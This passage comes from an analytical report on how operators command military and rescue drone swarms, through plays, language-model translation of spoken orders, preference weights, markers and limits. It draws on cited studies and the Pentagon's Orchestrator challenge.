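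Other concerns do not appear in the bids at all. *Extending Consensus-based Task Allocation Algorithms with Bid Intercession to Foster Mixed-Initiative* (Guillet, Grand and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three robots that bid to take medical supplies to earthquake survivors. The highest bid wins. A ground robot bids 10 because it is close, and two drones bid 8 and 6. But the operator knows that a fallen power line blocks the ground robot's route, and that the survivors' building is unstable and a heavy robot might make it collapse. The robots' bids reflect only distance and equipment. Engineers could add more factors, but each one requires more data and computation, and nobody can anticipate them all.

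Their remedy is to let the operator bid on a robot's behalf. The operator enters a bid of 11 for the second drone, marked with a higher priority than the drone's own bid of 6. The operator can send this bid to any robot, because the robots pass it on when they exchange lists as usual. The second drone then wins the task. If either drone would do, the operator can instead multiply both drones' bids by ten and let them compete, and the first drone wins by 80 to 60. The robots continue to allocate all other tasks as before.

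This method, which the team tested in simulation, lets the operator influence the auction without taking over the whole allocation. If the operator of the 60 drones learned that families were sheltering in one block, they could make sure that only unarmed drones won the task of searching it. But the operator has to notice the problem first, and the drones can settle auctions much faster than a person can review them.

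### Choosing the words of command

The operator needs a set of orders to give the swarm, however the swarm works internally. Andrew Ilachinski, a military analyst quoted by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, thinks the main difficulty is designing a "language" of command that is precise enough to "yield unambiguous swarm behaviour" yet simple enough for an operator who may not be able to program. Everyday military language is short, familiar and simple enough, but it is not precise enough because it relies on the listener to work out what the speaker means.

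In *A Tactical Command Approach to Human Control of Vehicle Swarms*, Beal (2012) proposed basing the command language on geometry. Human "officers" would divide a swarm into units, assign some units to other officers, and order each unit to move or change shape. Beal thought it unreasonable to expect vehicles to obey "take that hill" any time soon, because that order depends so much on human understanding. But they could obey "spread out and advance 200 meters", which only requires them to increase their spacing and shift their position.

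To carry out such an order, the software treats a unit as a continuous sheet of material spread over the ground. It calculates a velocity for every point on the sheet, and each vehicle moves at the velocity calculated for its position. Orders about spacing, position and shape each produce a set of velocities, which the software adds together. An officer can therefore combine orders freely, for instance to have a unit form a thin line while it advances. Each vehicle then adjusts its velocity to avoid collisions, and leaves the unit when it needs fuel. Because the order applies to the sheet, it doesn't need to change when vehicles come and go.

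An officer can combine Beal's few geometric terms into a great many orders, while each of CCAST's plays does one complete job. But the officer using Beal's terms has to translate a purpose into movements. To survey a building, that officer would have to work out where the vehicles should go to see all four walls, whereas CCAST's operator could ask for the survey itself.

Even geometric terms do not make sense everywhere. Beal notes that boats in Boston Harbor cannot always "form a triangle", because islands and peninsulas may lie between the corners. "Shortest path" and "boundary" still have a clear meaning there, so they are safer terms for a command language. Beal tested several manoeuvres with 100 simulated vehicles and acknowledged that some missions would need terms he had not included.

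Any fixed set of plays will have gaps. If the radar disappears into a multi-storey car park, for example, the operator may want drones to watch every exit and report each vehicle that leaves. CCAST had plays for surveying buildings, cordoning off an area and exploring interiors, all of which come close. If none is close enough, the operator has to place the drones one by one and loses most of the benefit of delegation. Miller's prototype likewise had no way to define a new top-level play. A language model can now interpret an unusual request and assemble existing plays to meet it, but it cannot give the drones new abilities.

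Engineers could fill gaps by adding plays, but this would lengthen the menus and give the operator more to remember. The experience at Fort Campbell is a poor guide to how well soldiers would manage, because both CCAST operators had helped to develop the system and each used its interface for three to eight hours a week. They knew what every play would do because they worked with the people who had written it.

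Operators without that background may wrongly assume they know what a play does from its name. Drones ordered to "secure" a city block might watch the streets, stop people from leaving, stop people from entering, or attack anyone who crosses a line. Soldiers would work out which was meant from their wider orders, or ask, but drones do whatever was decided by whoever wrote the play, perhaps months earlier and for a different mission.

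The meaning of "secure" shifts easily in CCAST's terminology. Adams and colleagues write that the third phase of a mission focused on "securing" a high-value target, and that robots with an "anti-personnel" payload could "secure" an adversary. Brown and Adams give "neutralize the verified hostile" as an example of the same phase. The difference did not matter at Fort Campbell, where the adversaries were markers. With real people and weapons, an operator who selected "secure" would need to know whether the drones would guard someone or kill them.

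## Orders in ordinary language

An operator may want drones to watch every exit of a car park when the menu has no play for it. The operator could instead give the order in ordinary language, and a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, could turn it into tasks.

The idea appeals to armed forces because soldiers already give orders in words. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wants them to direct drones in "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of clicking through menus or programming behaviours, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). A spoken order also leaves the operator's hands and eyes free, and it can stay the same length as the swarm grows.

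### One order, step by step

*Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language* (De Cubber and Doroftei, 2026) describes a series of steps for turning an order in ordinary language into drone flight. The paper, from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, presents a design without test results. A single order to the 60 drones shows how the design would work.

Suppose the drones are searching the twelve blocks, five to a block, when one reports that the radar has driven into a multi-storey car park with three exits. The operator says, "Radar's in the car park in block seven. Watch the exits with two drones, and stay with it if it comes out."

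Speech recognition software first turns the spoken order into text. In a noisy command post, it may transcribe "seven" as "eleven". If block eleven also has a car park, the later steps may all work correctly and still send the drones to the wrong place.

The language model then converts the text into what De Cubber and Doroftei call a structured intent, which is like a form with fixed fields.

| Field | Entry |
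|---|---|
| Task | Observe, then follow |
| Place | Three exits of the car park in block seven |
| Number of drones | Two in all, or two at each exit? |
| Condition for following | The radar comes out |
| Limits | None stated |
| End of task | None stated |

The order doesn't make clear how many drones the operator wants. Two drones could probably see all three exits from opposite corners of the building, so the operator may mean two in all, or may want a pair at each exit, which takes six. De Cubber and Doroftei want the software to avoid assumptions that the operator has not stated, although they leave better handling of ambiguity to future work. The software could ask whether the operator wants two drones in all or two at each exit. If the operator answers "each", the software sets the entry to six.

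Deciding which ambiguities to ask the operator about is harder, because nearly every order has several. "Watch" doesn't specify an altitude, for example, but if the operator had to answer a question about that too, using ordinary language would be no easier than using the menu. A sensible rule would be to ask only when the possible readings differ in something the operator is likely to care about, such as how many drones leave the search, where they may go or whether they may use force.

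Next, the software builds a plan from tasks that engineers have prepared, such as flying to a point, holding position and observing, or following a vehicle. It also chooses the drones, as it would for a play. It picks the nearest six with enough battery, which are the five already over block seven and one from block eight.

Ordinary software, rather than the language model, should then check the plan. It compares every task with the list of permitted ones, confirms that the drones have the right cameras, keeps their routes apart and rejects any route through a closed area. If attacking is not on the list, the software rejects an order to "take it out". In this case, "stay with it" has no limit, and the radar might drive out of the twelve blocks, beyond which the drones have no clearance to fly. The software therefore adds the boundary of the search area as a limit.

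The operator now gets a read-back, a short summary of what the swarm is about to do. It might state that six drones will watch the car park, two at each exit, that they will follow the radar only as far as the boundary, and that no drones will search the rest of block seven, a consequence the operator hadn't asked for. If the operator is not certain that the vehicle was the radar, they may prefer to take three of the drones from a block where the search has finished.

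Once the operator confirms, the software sends the tasks to the drones and reports progress in the same terms as the order, such as "north exit covered", instead of listing the altitudes and battery levels of six drones.

### Six models on four missions

*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models run a mission once somebody has stated it. The system gives the model commands, called tools, for actions such as reading a drone's position, sending it somewhere or landing it. The model calls some tools and uses the results to choose the next ones, with no human involved until the mission ends.

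They gave six models four missions with ten simulated drones, and ran each combination ten times from the same starting positions. In two missions, one with a planning tool that calculated where each drone should hover and one without, the drones had to spread out to photograph a 400-by-300-metre rectangle. In another, they had to form a star. In the last, they had to collect readings from four ground sensors and switch on irrigation if the readings met a simple rule. The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten for five of the models.

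| Model | Coverage, with planning tool | Coverage, without it | Star formation | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| GPT 5.2 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sixth model, Qwen3 8B, is small enough to run on modest hardware. It formed the star twice, rarely completed the coverage mission with the planning tool, and failed every run of the other two missions.

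The two coverage missions had different success criteria, which makes GPT 5.2's scores of two out of ten with the planning tool and ten out of ten without it hard to compare. With the tool, every drone had to reach its assigned place, land and switch off its motors. Without it, a run succeeded if a single drone took off and later landed inside the rectangle, with no collisions. GPT's ten out of ten is therefore a weak result, and its two out of ten is partly because drones often reached the right places but didn't finish landing. Grok and GLM did worse without the tool even though the test was easier, so the tool clearly helped them.

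Drones collided while forming the star, three times in GPT's ten runs and twice in GLM's. Iannoli and colleagues deliberately made this mission hard by sending drones to distant places in the star, so that their paths were likely to cross, and by spacing the drones only five metres apart.

The irrigation results are more worrying for the use of models to apply a commander's conditions. The rule was to irrigate if average humidity was below 57 per cent or the temperature was above 30 degrees. GPT and DeepSeek each collected all the readings in nine runs out of ten, but made the right decision in only four. GPT tended to switch the water on when it should have stayed off, while DeepSeek tended to leave it off when it should have been on. A few lines of ordinary code would apply this rule correctly every time. This suggests that a swarm should use the model to read the condition from the order,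 and code to test whether the condition holds.

The software also had guardrails, which were short written reminders it inserted when something seemed to be going wrong. For example, if the model tried to end the mission while some drones were still flying or armed, the software reminded it to check their actual state. Iannoli and colleagues conclude that guardrails made the system more robust, but they did not test it without them, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Some runs still ended with drones that had not landed or switched off. The model still has to interpret a written reminder, whereas a program can block the mission from ending until every drone is down.

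These models date from around the end of 2025, and several were small or built for speed, so current ones would probably do better. Their inconsistency may take longer to disappear. In the coverage and formation missions, each model succeeded in some runs and failed in others, despite receiving the same order and starting positions. A successful rehearsal in a simulator therefore does not show that the next run will succeed. Even GLM's ten successes out of ten are statistically compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four. Operators can reduce this risk by using the model before launch, testing the plan it produces, and storing that plan so that they can call it again unchanged.

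### Behaviour trees and the limits of a syntax check

In *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026), the model writes one complete program for the robots, and software checks the program before any robot moves.

The program is a behaviour tree, a branching diagram that a robot runs through repeatedly to determine what to do. The tips of the branches are actions, such as "follow the radar", and conditions, such as "the radar is visible". The points where branches meet control the order in which they run. One type, a sequence, runs its branches in turn and stops if one fails. Another, a fallback, tries its branches in turn until one works. For the car park, each drone could have a fallback whose first branch is a sequence that checks whether the radar is visible and then follows it, and whose second branch is the action of watching the exit. The drone would watch the exit until the radar appeared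 and then follow it.

CommandSwarm translates a spoken or typed order into English, then filters out unsafe requests. The language model receives the order with a list of every permitted action and condition, and writes the tree. A parser, a conventional program that reads the tree piece by piece, rejects any tree containing anything not on the list. Majeed and Majid sort the rejected outputs into four kinds: answers not in the required format at all, answers with format errors, incomplete trees, and trees with nonexistent actions.

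Majeed and Majid screened eleven open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, small enough to run without a data centre, on five short scenarios, then tested the best three on 50 more orders. Falcon3, the model they chose, produced no valid trees when its instructions contained no worked examples. With two examples, 94 per cent of its trees were valid. They then trained it further on 2,063 artificial pairs of orders and trees, which raised the share of valid trees to 72 per cent without examples and 98 per cent with two.

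All these percentages measure how often the parser accepted the tree, but the parser can accept a tree that gives the drone the wrong behaviour. If the model swapped the two branches in the car park example, the drone would always watch the exit and never reach the branch that tells it to follow, so it would film the radar driving away. The parser would accept that tree because every action in it is on the permitted list. Majeed and Majid acknowledge that their checks keep unsupported actions out but do not prove that the swarm will behave safely, and they did not measure how well the safety filter works.

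### Time and workload

Neither experiment measured the benefit to the operator. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) had ten drone operators, from novices to experts, direct three drones in a simulated disaster response. One drone mapped obstacles, another searched for survivors with an infrared camera and the third relayed messages. Each operator tried four methods in each of ten scenes, for 400 trials in all.

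| Method | Missions completed | Average time | Workload score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the code by hand | 87% | 1,295 seconds | 71.2 |
| Language model with no added knowledge | 11% | 393 seconds | 68.5 |
| Full system, plan not reviewed | 62% | 387 seconds | 42.8 |
| Full system, operator reviews the plan | 94% | 463 seconds | 28.3 |

Compared with writing code, the full system cut the average time by almost two thirds and the workload score by 42.9 points, or 60 per cent. Ji and colleagues understate this as a 42.9 per cent drop. But hardly any operator would write Python during an emergency. A good menu of plays would be a fairer comparison. The experiment did not include one, so it cannot show that speaking is easier than choosing from a menu.

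The figures are better evidence for review, which added 76 seconds on average and raised the success rate from 62 to 94 per cent. Half of the failures without review involved zones of dangerous wind that appeared during the mission, and an operator who had received a weather alert could tell the system to avoid part of the area. Some of the benefit therefore came from information the model did not have, rather than from the operator noticing mistakes in its reasoning. It is unclear whether reviewing is tiring, because Ji and colleagues report a lower workload with review than without it in their results table but reverse the two scores in the text.

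*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) applies newer models to reconnaissance. The operator writes one sentence, for example that the houses need checking because one might be on fire. A language model on the ground marks up to 15 points on an old aerial map, and fixed software divides them among up to five drones. Each drone carries a small image model that picks out pictures of the incident. The drones found the incident in 244 of 255 simulated missions. In five of the 11 failures, the language model had marked no point near the incident, so no drone went there. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but its image model did not pick it out.

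One sentence was enough to command any number of drones, but adding drones shortened the flight only modestly, from 505 seconds with one drone to 363 with five. With *N* drones, the flight lasted about 332 + 174/*N* seconds. The 332 seconds are mostly the journey to the area and back, which every drone has to make, so sharing the work reduces only the remaining 174. When computing time is included, nearly all of the time saved came from adding the second drone.

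A typical mission would still leave an operator 37 pictures to check, and in the wildfire missions, typically only a little over half of them showed the fire. No people took part in the study, so the workload of checking the pictures is unknown.

Giving a spoken order also takes longer than pressing a button. The faster of two speech translation systems that Majeed and Majid tried took about four seconds per command, before any planning began. That delay hardly matters when the operator is setting drones to watch a car park, but it matters much more when drones are crashing and someone has to recall the rest. A swarm that takes spoken orders therefore still needs a stop button that does not depend on a language model.

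### What a read-back can catch

A read-back protects the operator only if it describes what the drones will do. In an early version of Sautenkov and colleagues' system, the language model wrote the code that sent out the drones, and one model rescaled the map coordinates without warning, which shifted every route. A summary written by the same model could have described the drones inspecting the houses when the coordinates would have sent them to a field. Sautenkov and colleagues then moved the geometric calculations into fixed tools that the model could call but not rewrite.

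For the same reason, the read-back should come from the finished plan rather than from the model's description of it. In the car park example, software could draw the six positions on a map, where an operator would see at once that they were over block eleven. Words alone are a poor check on a misheard number, because an operator who has just said "seven" may well read "eleven" without noticing.

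The operator also has to check what the system shows. Ji and colleagues gave each operator a short summary and made the model's reasoning and full code available. Someone with 60 drones in the air will probably read the summary at most, and after twenty correct summaries in a row may confirm the next without reading it. Psychologists call this tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it "automation bias". Ji and colleagues report that when an operator objected, the system produced a successful new plan 97 per cent of the time. That figure leaves out bad plans that operators approved, so it doesn't measure how often they miss errors. A direct test would be to plant errors in some read-backs, preferably late in a long shift, and count how many the operators catch.

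Asking for fewer confirmations might help. If the operator has to approve every small move, the important read-backs look like all the others. The software could carry out minor orders, such as photographing a roof again, without asking, and save the read-back for orders that take many drones off their work or send them somewhere new.

### The Orchestrator challenge

The largest public effort to put such software into military use is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, launched it with Donovan's group and the Navy on 13 January 2026. The challenge offered up to $100 million in awards and gave companies until 25 January to apply. The plan was a series of sprints, and companies had to complete each one to enter the next. Successful companies could move straight on to further contracts.

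Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* reports that one earlier Navy trial used about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres and another relied on choreographed flight. The Orchestrator has to do more, turning voice, text and touch into instructions for vehicles of many makes. According to NextGen Defense, it must also be software only, need little modification of existing vehicles, stay within limits the operator sets, and keep working without access to cloud data.

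The last requirement could be hard to meet, because a model that runs on equipment in the field may need to be small, and Qwen3 8B, the smallest of the six models Iannoli and colleagues tested, did badly. Extra support can partly make up for a model's small size. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, reference material about the drones and the task, together with worked examples, raised the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter model from 11 to 62 per cent, even without human review.

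The companies took on different shares of the work. OpenAI joined two defence technology companies that the Pentagon had selected, and its technology would only translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). It would not help operate the swarm, integrate weapons or choose targets. DroneDJ (2026) reports that Applied Intuition led one bid that OpenAI supported. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were reportedly working together on the entire project, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

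Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) revealed in April that Google's proposal had been among the successful ones, but that the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review. UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a longer version of the story, gives the official reason as a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson said that Google wanted to concentrate on work where its models were most effective, and did not answer questions about the review. Anthropic also applied, after concluding that its proposal stayed within the company's own limits on autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon did not select it.

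OpenAI's restriction matches the wishes of several defence officials, who told Bloomberg that generative AI should translate commands but not control the drones' behaviour. The line between the two is not clear. In the car park example, translating the order meant deciding whether two drones or six would go. Such decisions matter more in the later stages of the contest, which UAS Vision says cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and then "launch to termination". If an operator orders an attack on "the launcher by the school" and two launchers are parked there, deciding which one the phrase refers to means choosing the target. Unless the software prompts the operator to clarify, it makes that choice itself, even if its developer describes its role as translation.

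When the department announced on 19 November that the programme had advanced, it promised to publish the results once the challenge was complete, according to Newsroom America. The challenge was planned to last six months. Ten months after the launch, the department had still not published how often any company's software misunderstood an order.

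## Changing goals, preferences and limits during a mission

An operator can redirect a swarm without giving it a new task. In the radar search, the operator can leave the order to search twelve blocks in place and change how much danger the 60 drones accept, which places attract them or where they may fly. The drones then choose different actions themselves. One change can reach the whole swarm, which makes this method quick but also means that a mistake can affect every drone.

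### A score with one weight

To choose between two places to search, a drone needs some way of comparing them. A simple one is to give each place a score:

score = information gained − (preference weight × threat)

Information is an estimate of how much the drone would learn at a location, and threat is an estimate of the danger to the drone. The preference weight sets how much information the drone will give up to avoid one unit of threat. Engineers call a formula that combines quantities this way a utility function or objective function.

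Suppose area A offers a gain of 10 and a threat of 6, while area B offers a gain of 6 and a threat of 1.

| Preference weight | Score of area A | Score of area B | Drone's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 | A |
| 0.8 | 10 − 4.8 = 5.2 | 6 − 0.8 = 5.2 | Tie |
| 1 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 6 − 1 = 5 | B |

Area A offers 4 more units of information than area B but 5 more units of threat, so drones switch from A to B when the weight on threat passes 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. If all 60 drones use these estimates, raising the weight from 0.79 to 0.81 sends all of them to B, and raising it further to 5 moves none. The size of an adjustment is therefore a poor guide to its effect.

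The swarm moves more gradually if the drones' scores differ. For example, if each drone also takes one point off whichever area is farther away, a drone near B switches at a weight of 0.6 and a drone near A at a weight of 1. Between those weights, the swarm splits. An operator who wants to move only a few drones can send the new weight to one sub-swarm. Either way, the message is very short, which helps when the radio link is poor.

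### Five priorities under time pressure

*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) tested how well people could adjust such a formula during a mission. Thirty students and researchers each supervised four simulated vehicles that looked for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. The vehicles divided the tasks by auction.

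The formula had five priorities: covering new ground, carrying out searches the operator requested, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. One group could switch on any combination of them, another could switch on only one at a time, and a third had a fixed formula. Each priority had a weight of 1 when on and 0.05 when off, except destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of 0 when off.

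The groups did about equally well overall in ground covered, targets found and tracked, and hostile targets destroyed. But people who could combine priorities were more confident and answered questions about the mission more accurately than the other groups. They changed their priorities about 12 times in a 20-minute mission, compared with 28 times for people who could choose only one priority.

In one mission, the orders changed every five minutes. The one-priority group found the most targets in the first five minutes, when the main order was to search. But three of its ten members destroyed a hostile target in the first ten minutes, when their orders forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. Clare and colleagues could not tell whether the interface, inexperience or poor training caused the violations.

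In that group, the software planned an attack only if the operator had selected that priority, and the operator also had to approve each launch. The three must therefore have done both. The ban existed only in a text message, and the software did not enforce it.

### Markers, leaders and spacing

A preference weight applies everywhere, but an operator often wants to influence the drones in only one place. Map markers can do this by raising or lowering the scores of nearby areas. At a weight of 1, an attracting marker worth 2 points would raise area A's score from 4 to 6 and bring the drones back from B, without making them take more risks elsewhere. Scharre suggests using such markers to attract drones to targets and repel them from threats.

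The survey by Kolling and colleagues describes a design in which the operator marks regions as "hot" if they probably contain targets and "cold" if they probably don't. These marks are suggestions, and each drone has a "conformity" setting that determines whether it follows them. The designers reported no tests with users.

Simulated pheromones are markers that fade with time, like the chemical trails that ants leave. If a marker with a strength of 8 loses half its strength every five minutes, its strength is 1 after 15 minutes. Fading suits the search for a mobile radar, because an old sighting soon becomes useless. It also removes instructions that the operator has forgotten, but the operator has to renew the ones that still matter. In one simulation covered by the survey, operators used pheromones to control up to 50,000 robots.

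For long patrols, *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control* (Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen, 2021) proposes a signal that builds up wherever no drone has been and disappears when one visits. Each drone heads towards a strong signal, so the swarm keeps returning to neglected places. The operator can add or remove territory by painting on a digital map, or attract drones to one spot by putting a large amount of signal there (a "honeypot").

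An operator can also steer one drone by hand and let the others respond to it. In a simulation by Saffre and colleagues, 36 drones arranged themselves around a leader. Each responded to the leader and to its own two nearest neighbours, moving towards any that was farther away than a set distance and away from any that was closer.

The operator could also change that distance, the drones' target speed and their acceleration. With a low speed and high acceleration, the drones settled into a regular grid, which suits an even survey of an area. Increasing the distance spread the grid over more ground. With a high speed and low acceleration, the drones roamed around the group's centre on paths that were hard to predict, a pattern that might suit scouting around something that needs protection.

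Some leader robots have been useful in tests. In a small user study that Kolling and colleagues summarise, a swarm with one hand-steered robot was significantly better at finding radiation sources than a fully autonomous swarm. In other work, operators generally had better control when robots could recognise the leader and copy its heading. When the robots' sensors were very unreliable, several leaders that the other robots could not recognise worked better, each shifting the average direction of its neighbours.

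### Selecting robots or placing beacons

*Human-Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013) compared giving instructions to selected robots with changing the robots' surroundings. The 32 participants, most of them students, directed simulated swarms of 50 to 200 robots in a foraging task. Objects appeared at random places, about one every four seconds, and each held up to 50 units of information. Robots had to approach an object to collect its information, then pass it to a base through a chain of other robots. Objects lost value while no robot was close enough to collect from them.

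After 25 minutes of training, each participant carried out seven five-minute missions in five environments, which ranged from open ground to a cluttered area that participants had to explore without a map. Everyone could choose from the same seven behaviours, such as stop, come here, spread out and wander at random. One group drew a rectangle around some robots and chose a behaviour for them. The other group placed beacons, and any robot that came within range of a beacon switched to that beacon's behaviour. A beacon stayed in place until the operator removed it.

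These are the average results per mission with 100 robots:

| | Selection | Beacons |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 779 | 627 |
| Instructions given | 56 | 39 |
| Robots affected by each instruction | 10 | 30 |
| Changes of behaviour by individual robots | 428 | 1,027 |

People using beacons gave fewer instructions than people using selection but changed the behaviour of many more robots, and many of those changes seem to have done harm. Beacon users tended to score lower the more robots each instruction affected, but selection users showed no such pattern.

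Beacons still have advantages for some jobs. A few beacons can guide every arriving robot around an obstacle, while an operator using selection would have to direct each group as it arrived. A beacon can also broadcast to an area, so the operator need not know where the robots are. Kolling and colleagues suspect that beacons take more training, partly because a badly placed one keeps misdirecting robots until somebody removes it.

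On the open map, robots that wandered at random with no operator collected 64 per cent of the available information, compared with 49 per cent for the selection group and 38 per cent for the beacon group. Every mission began with the robots wandering at random, so participants would have done better on that map if they had given no commands.

People coped better with obstacles. On a map of rooms and corridors, the robots collected only 29 per cent by wandering randomly, compared with 35 per cent under selection and 30 per cent with beacons, although these differences were too small to be conclusive. With the best software, they collected 42 per cent.

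Another program made each robot approach any object it sensed and stay until it had finished collecting. An operator using beacons to produce the same behavior would have needed three actions for each of about 75 objects, or about 225 actions in five minutes. Such a rule should be programmed into the robots so that the operator can handle what it does not cover.

Larger swarms were harder to direct. Their robots had weaker sensors and radios, so that every swarm had about the same total ability, and the software performed about equally well at every size. But when the swarm size rose from 50 to 200 robots, the share of information that operators collected fell from 37 to 31 per cent with selection and from 39 to 27 per cent with beacons.

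The experiment is good evidence that influencing many robots at once can backfire. It is weaker evidence about how trained operators would perform with pheromones or preference weights, because the participants were novices, nothing threatened their robots, and the beacons did not fade.

### Limits of area, time and action

A weight or a marker only makes a choice more or less attractive. At a weight of 1, the drones avoid area A, but they will go there if its expected gain rises above 11. A limit keeps them out however much information they could gain there.

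The 103 Perdix drones flew within a set area, or "box", instead of following individual flight plans. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Looming Swarm* (2019) reports that Will Roper, who had run the Pentagon office that developed the drones, struggled even to find a range for the test.

Officials know less about where an aircraft will be when it has a box instead of a flight plan, but they know it will stay inside the box, which is enough to keep other aircraft out of its way. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that fighter pilots already work like this on some missions, searching an assigned box for targets. But Roper saw no settled way for the Air Force to test and certify a swarm when nobody can specify the path of each aircraft.

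Changing a box during a mission is harder than drawing one beforehand. If the operator shrinks it, some drones may be left outside, and they need a rule for whether to fly back, land or wait. Drones also need a margin inside the boundary so that they can stop in time. A drone travelling at 10 metres a second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared covers another 10 metres before it stops. If its GPS position may also be wrong by 5 metres, as with CCAST's drones, it should start braking at least 15 metres from the boundary.

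A drone that misses an update to its permitted area will keep operating within the old one, so a time limit is often safer than a later order to stop. If every drone is set to leave the city at 14:30, a drone that loses its link at 14:10 will still leave. The operator can extend the deadline for drones that are in contact.

Limits can also cover actions. The operator might let the drones photograph and follow vehicles but forbid them to descend below 30 metres over the block where families are sheltering. The drones can still choose their own routes, and the operator does not have to find a preference weight that keeps them high enough.

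Too many limits can leave a swarm with little room to act. In the beacon experiment by Kolling and colleagues, robots could not move in ways that would break a required radio link. Participants could require the robots to keep every link or only enough to hold the network together, and the second option left the robots much freer to move. Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, describe a similar trade-off in which operators lose time by setting more constraints but risk unintended behaviour by setting fewer.

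### Missing factors and conflicting aims

A preference formula accounts only for the factors its designers included. Suppose the families are in area C, which has a gain of 8 and a threat of 1. At a weight of 1, area C scores 7 and beats both A and B. The threat in the formula is only the danger to the drones, so an operator who raises the weight to be careful may send the drones straight to the families. No weight can fix this, so somebody has to add the danger to civilians to the formula or set a limit.

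People may also consider things they weren't asked to. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier study in which six people planned drone missions and were told to maximise the value of the targets and minimise the time taken. The best plans by those two measures came from an interface that did not let people change the weights. Participants said afterwards that they had also considered other things, such as risk. The other plans may really have been worse, or the two measures may have left out something that mattered.

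Aims can conflict even when the formula includes them all. In the five-priority experiment, vehicles set to prioritize ground coverage ignored the operator's search requests and stopped actively tracking known targets. An operator who selected coverage to find a second radar could have lost track of the first. Markers can also conflict. A drone between an attracting marker and a repelling one may stop where their effects balance and be of no use in either place.

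### Oscillation and unexpected group behaviour

Drones that respond to one another can overshoot and then overcorrect. Saffre and colleagues give the example of two drones that hover 100 metres apart and are ordered to move to 50 metres apart. Each accelerates towards the other at 10 metres per second squared, up to a speed of 10 metres per second. If they start to brake only when they are 50 metres apart, they stop at 40. They then move apart, overshoot again, stop at 60, and keep swinging between the two distances.

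Lowering the drones' acceleration makes them swing more widely, though an operator might expect it to steady them. At 5 metres per second squared, they swing between 30 and 70 metres. The overshoot is the square of the speed divided by the acceleration, so halving the acceleration doubles it, while halving the speed cuts it to a quarter. Two drones could easily avoid the problem by braking early, but the calculation becomes almost impossible when dozens of drones push and pull on each other.

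Drones can also switch back and forth between areas. At a weight of 1, they prefer B to A by 5 points to 4. As they search B, there is less left to learn there, and once its gain falls from 6 to below 5, they all leave for A. Searching A soon lowers its score below B's, and they all turn back. Designers can reduce this switching by making a drone stay where it is unless another area scores better by a set margin. The software in the five-priority experiment used a margin for its alerts, prompting the operator to consider a new plan only if it scored at least 5 per cent better than the current one. A wide margin prevents needless switching but makes the swarm slower to respond to real changes.

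Adjusting one aim can also have group effects unrelated to that aim. If the drones over area A have been relaying messages from drones farther away, moving all the relays to B may cut off the distant drones. The operator then can't send the distant drones the old weight to undo the change.

Saffre and colleagues unexpectedly found that drones in their simulation could form isolated clusters if they did not always respond to the leader. Making every drone respond at all times fixed this, although clusters still formed briefly. They admit that they could easily have foreseen the problem, but warn that other group effects are subtler.

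### Trying a change in simulation first

A simulator on the operator's display could test a new setting on a copy of the swarm before the real drones receive it. With weights of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, it would show the mass move from A to B, and a long enough run could also reveal oscillation or a broken relay. Clare and colleagues gave operators a simple version of this tool. Operators could try to add a task to the plan and compare the result with the current schedule before accepting it.

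A single simulation may be misleading, because the outcome can depend on where the drones start. Saffre and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations from random starting positions for each of three acceleration settings. Raising the acceleration from 5 to 10 metres per second squared made the grid much more regular, but raising it from 10 to 15 made far less difference. An operator who knew this would take more care when adjusting the acceleration at the lower end of this range.

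But a simulation uses the same estimates as the operator. If the threat in area A is really 4 instead of 6, the weight at which the drones leave A is about 1.33 instead of 0.8. At a weight of 1, the simulator would show them leaving, while real drones that sensed the lower threat would stay. The simulator also cannot show the danger to families missing from the model, and it cannot predict an enemy's response unless someone has modelled the enemy, which nobody has done in CCAST's simulator.

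The operator could instead try the new weight on five real drones. That would test the estimates against conditions in the city, but it might miss problems that occur only when 60 drones arrive in area B together.

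## How many robots one operator can supervise

An operator can redirect 60 drones at once by changing a single preference weight, but someone still has to help a drone that gets stuck behind a crane. The number of robots one person can supervise therefore depends heavily on how often individual robots need attention and whether the operator notices when they do.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. Researchers calculate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to bring the robot back to acceptable work.

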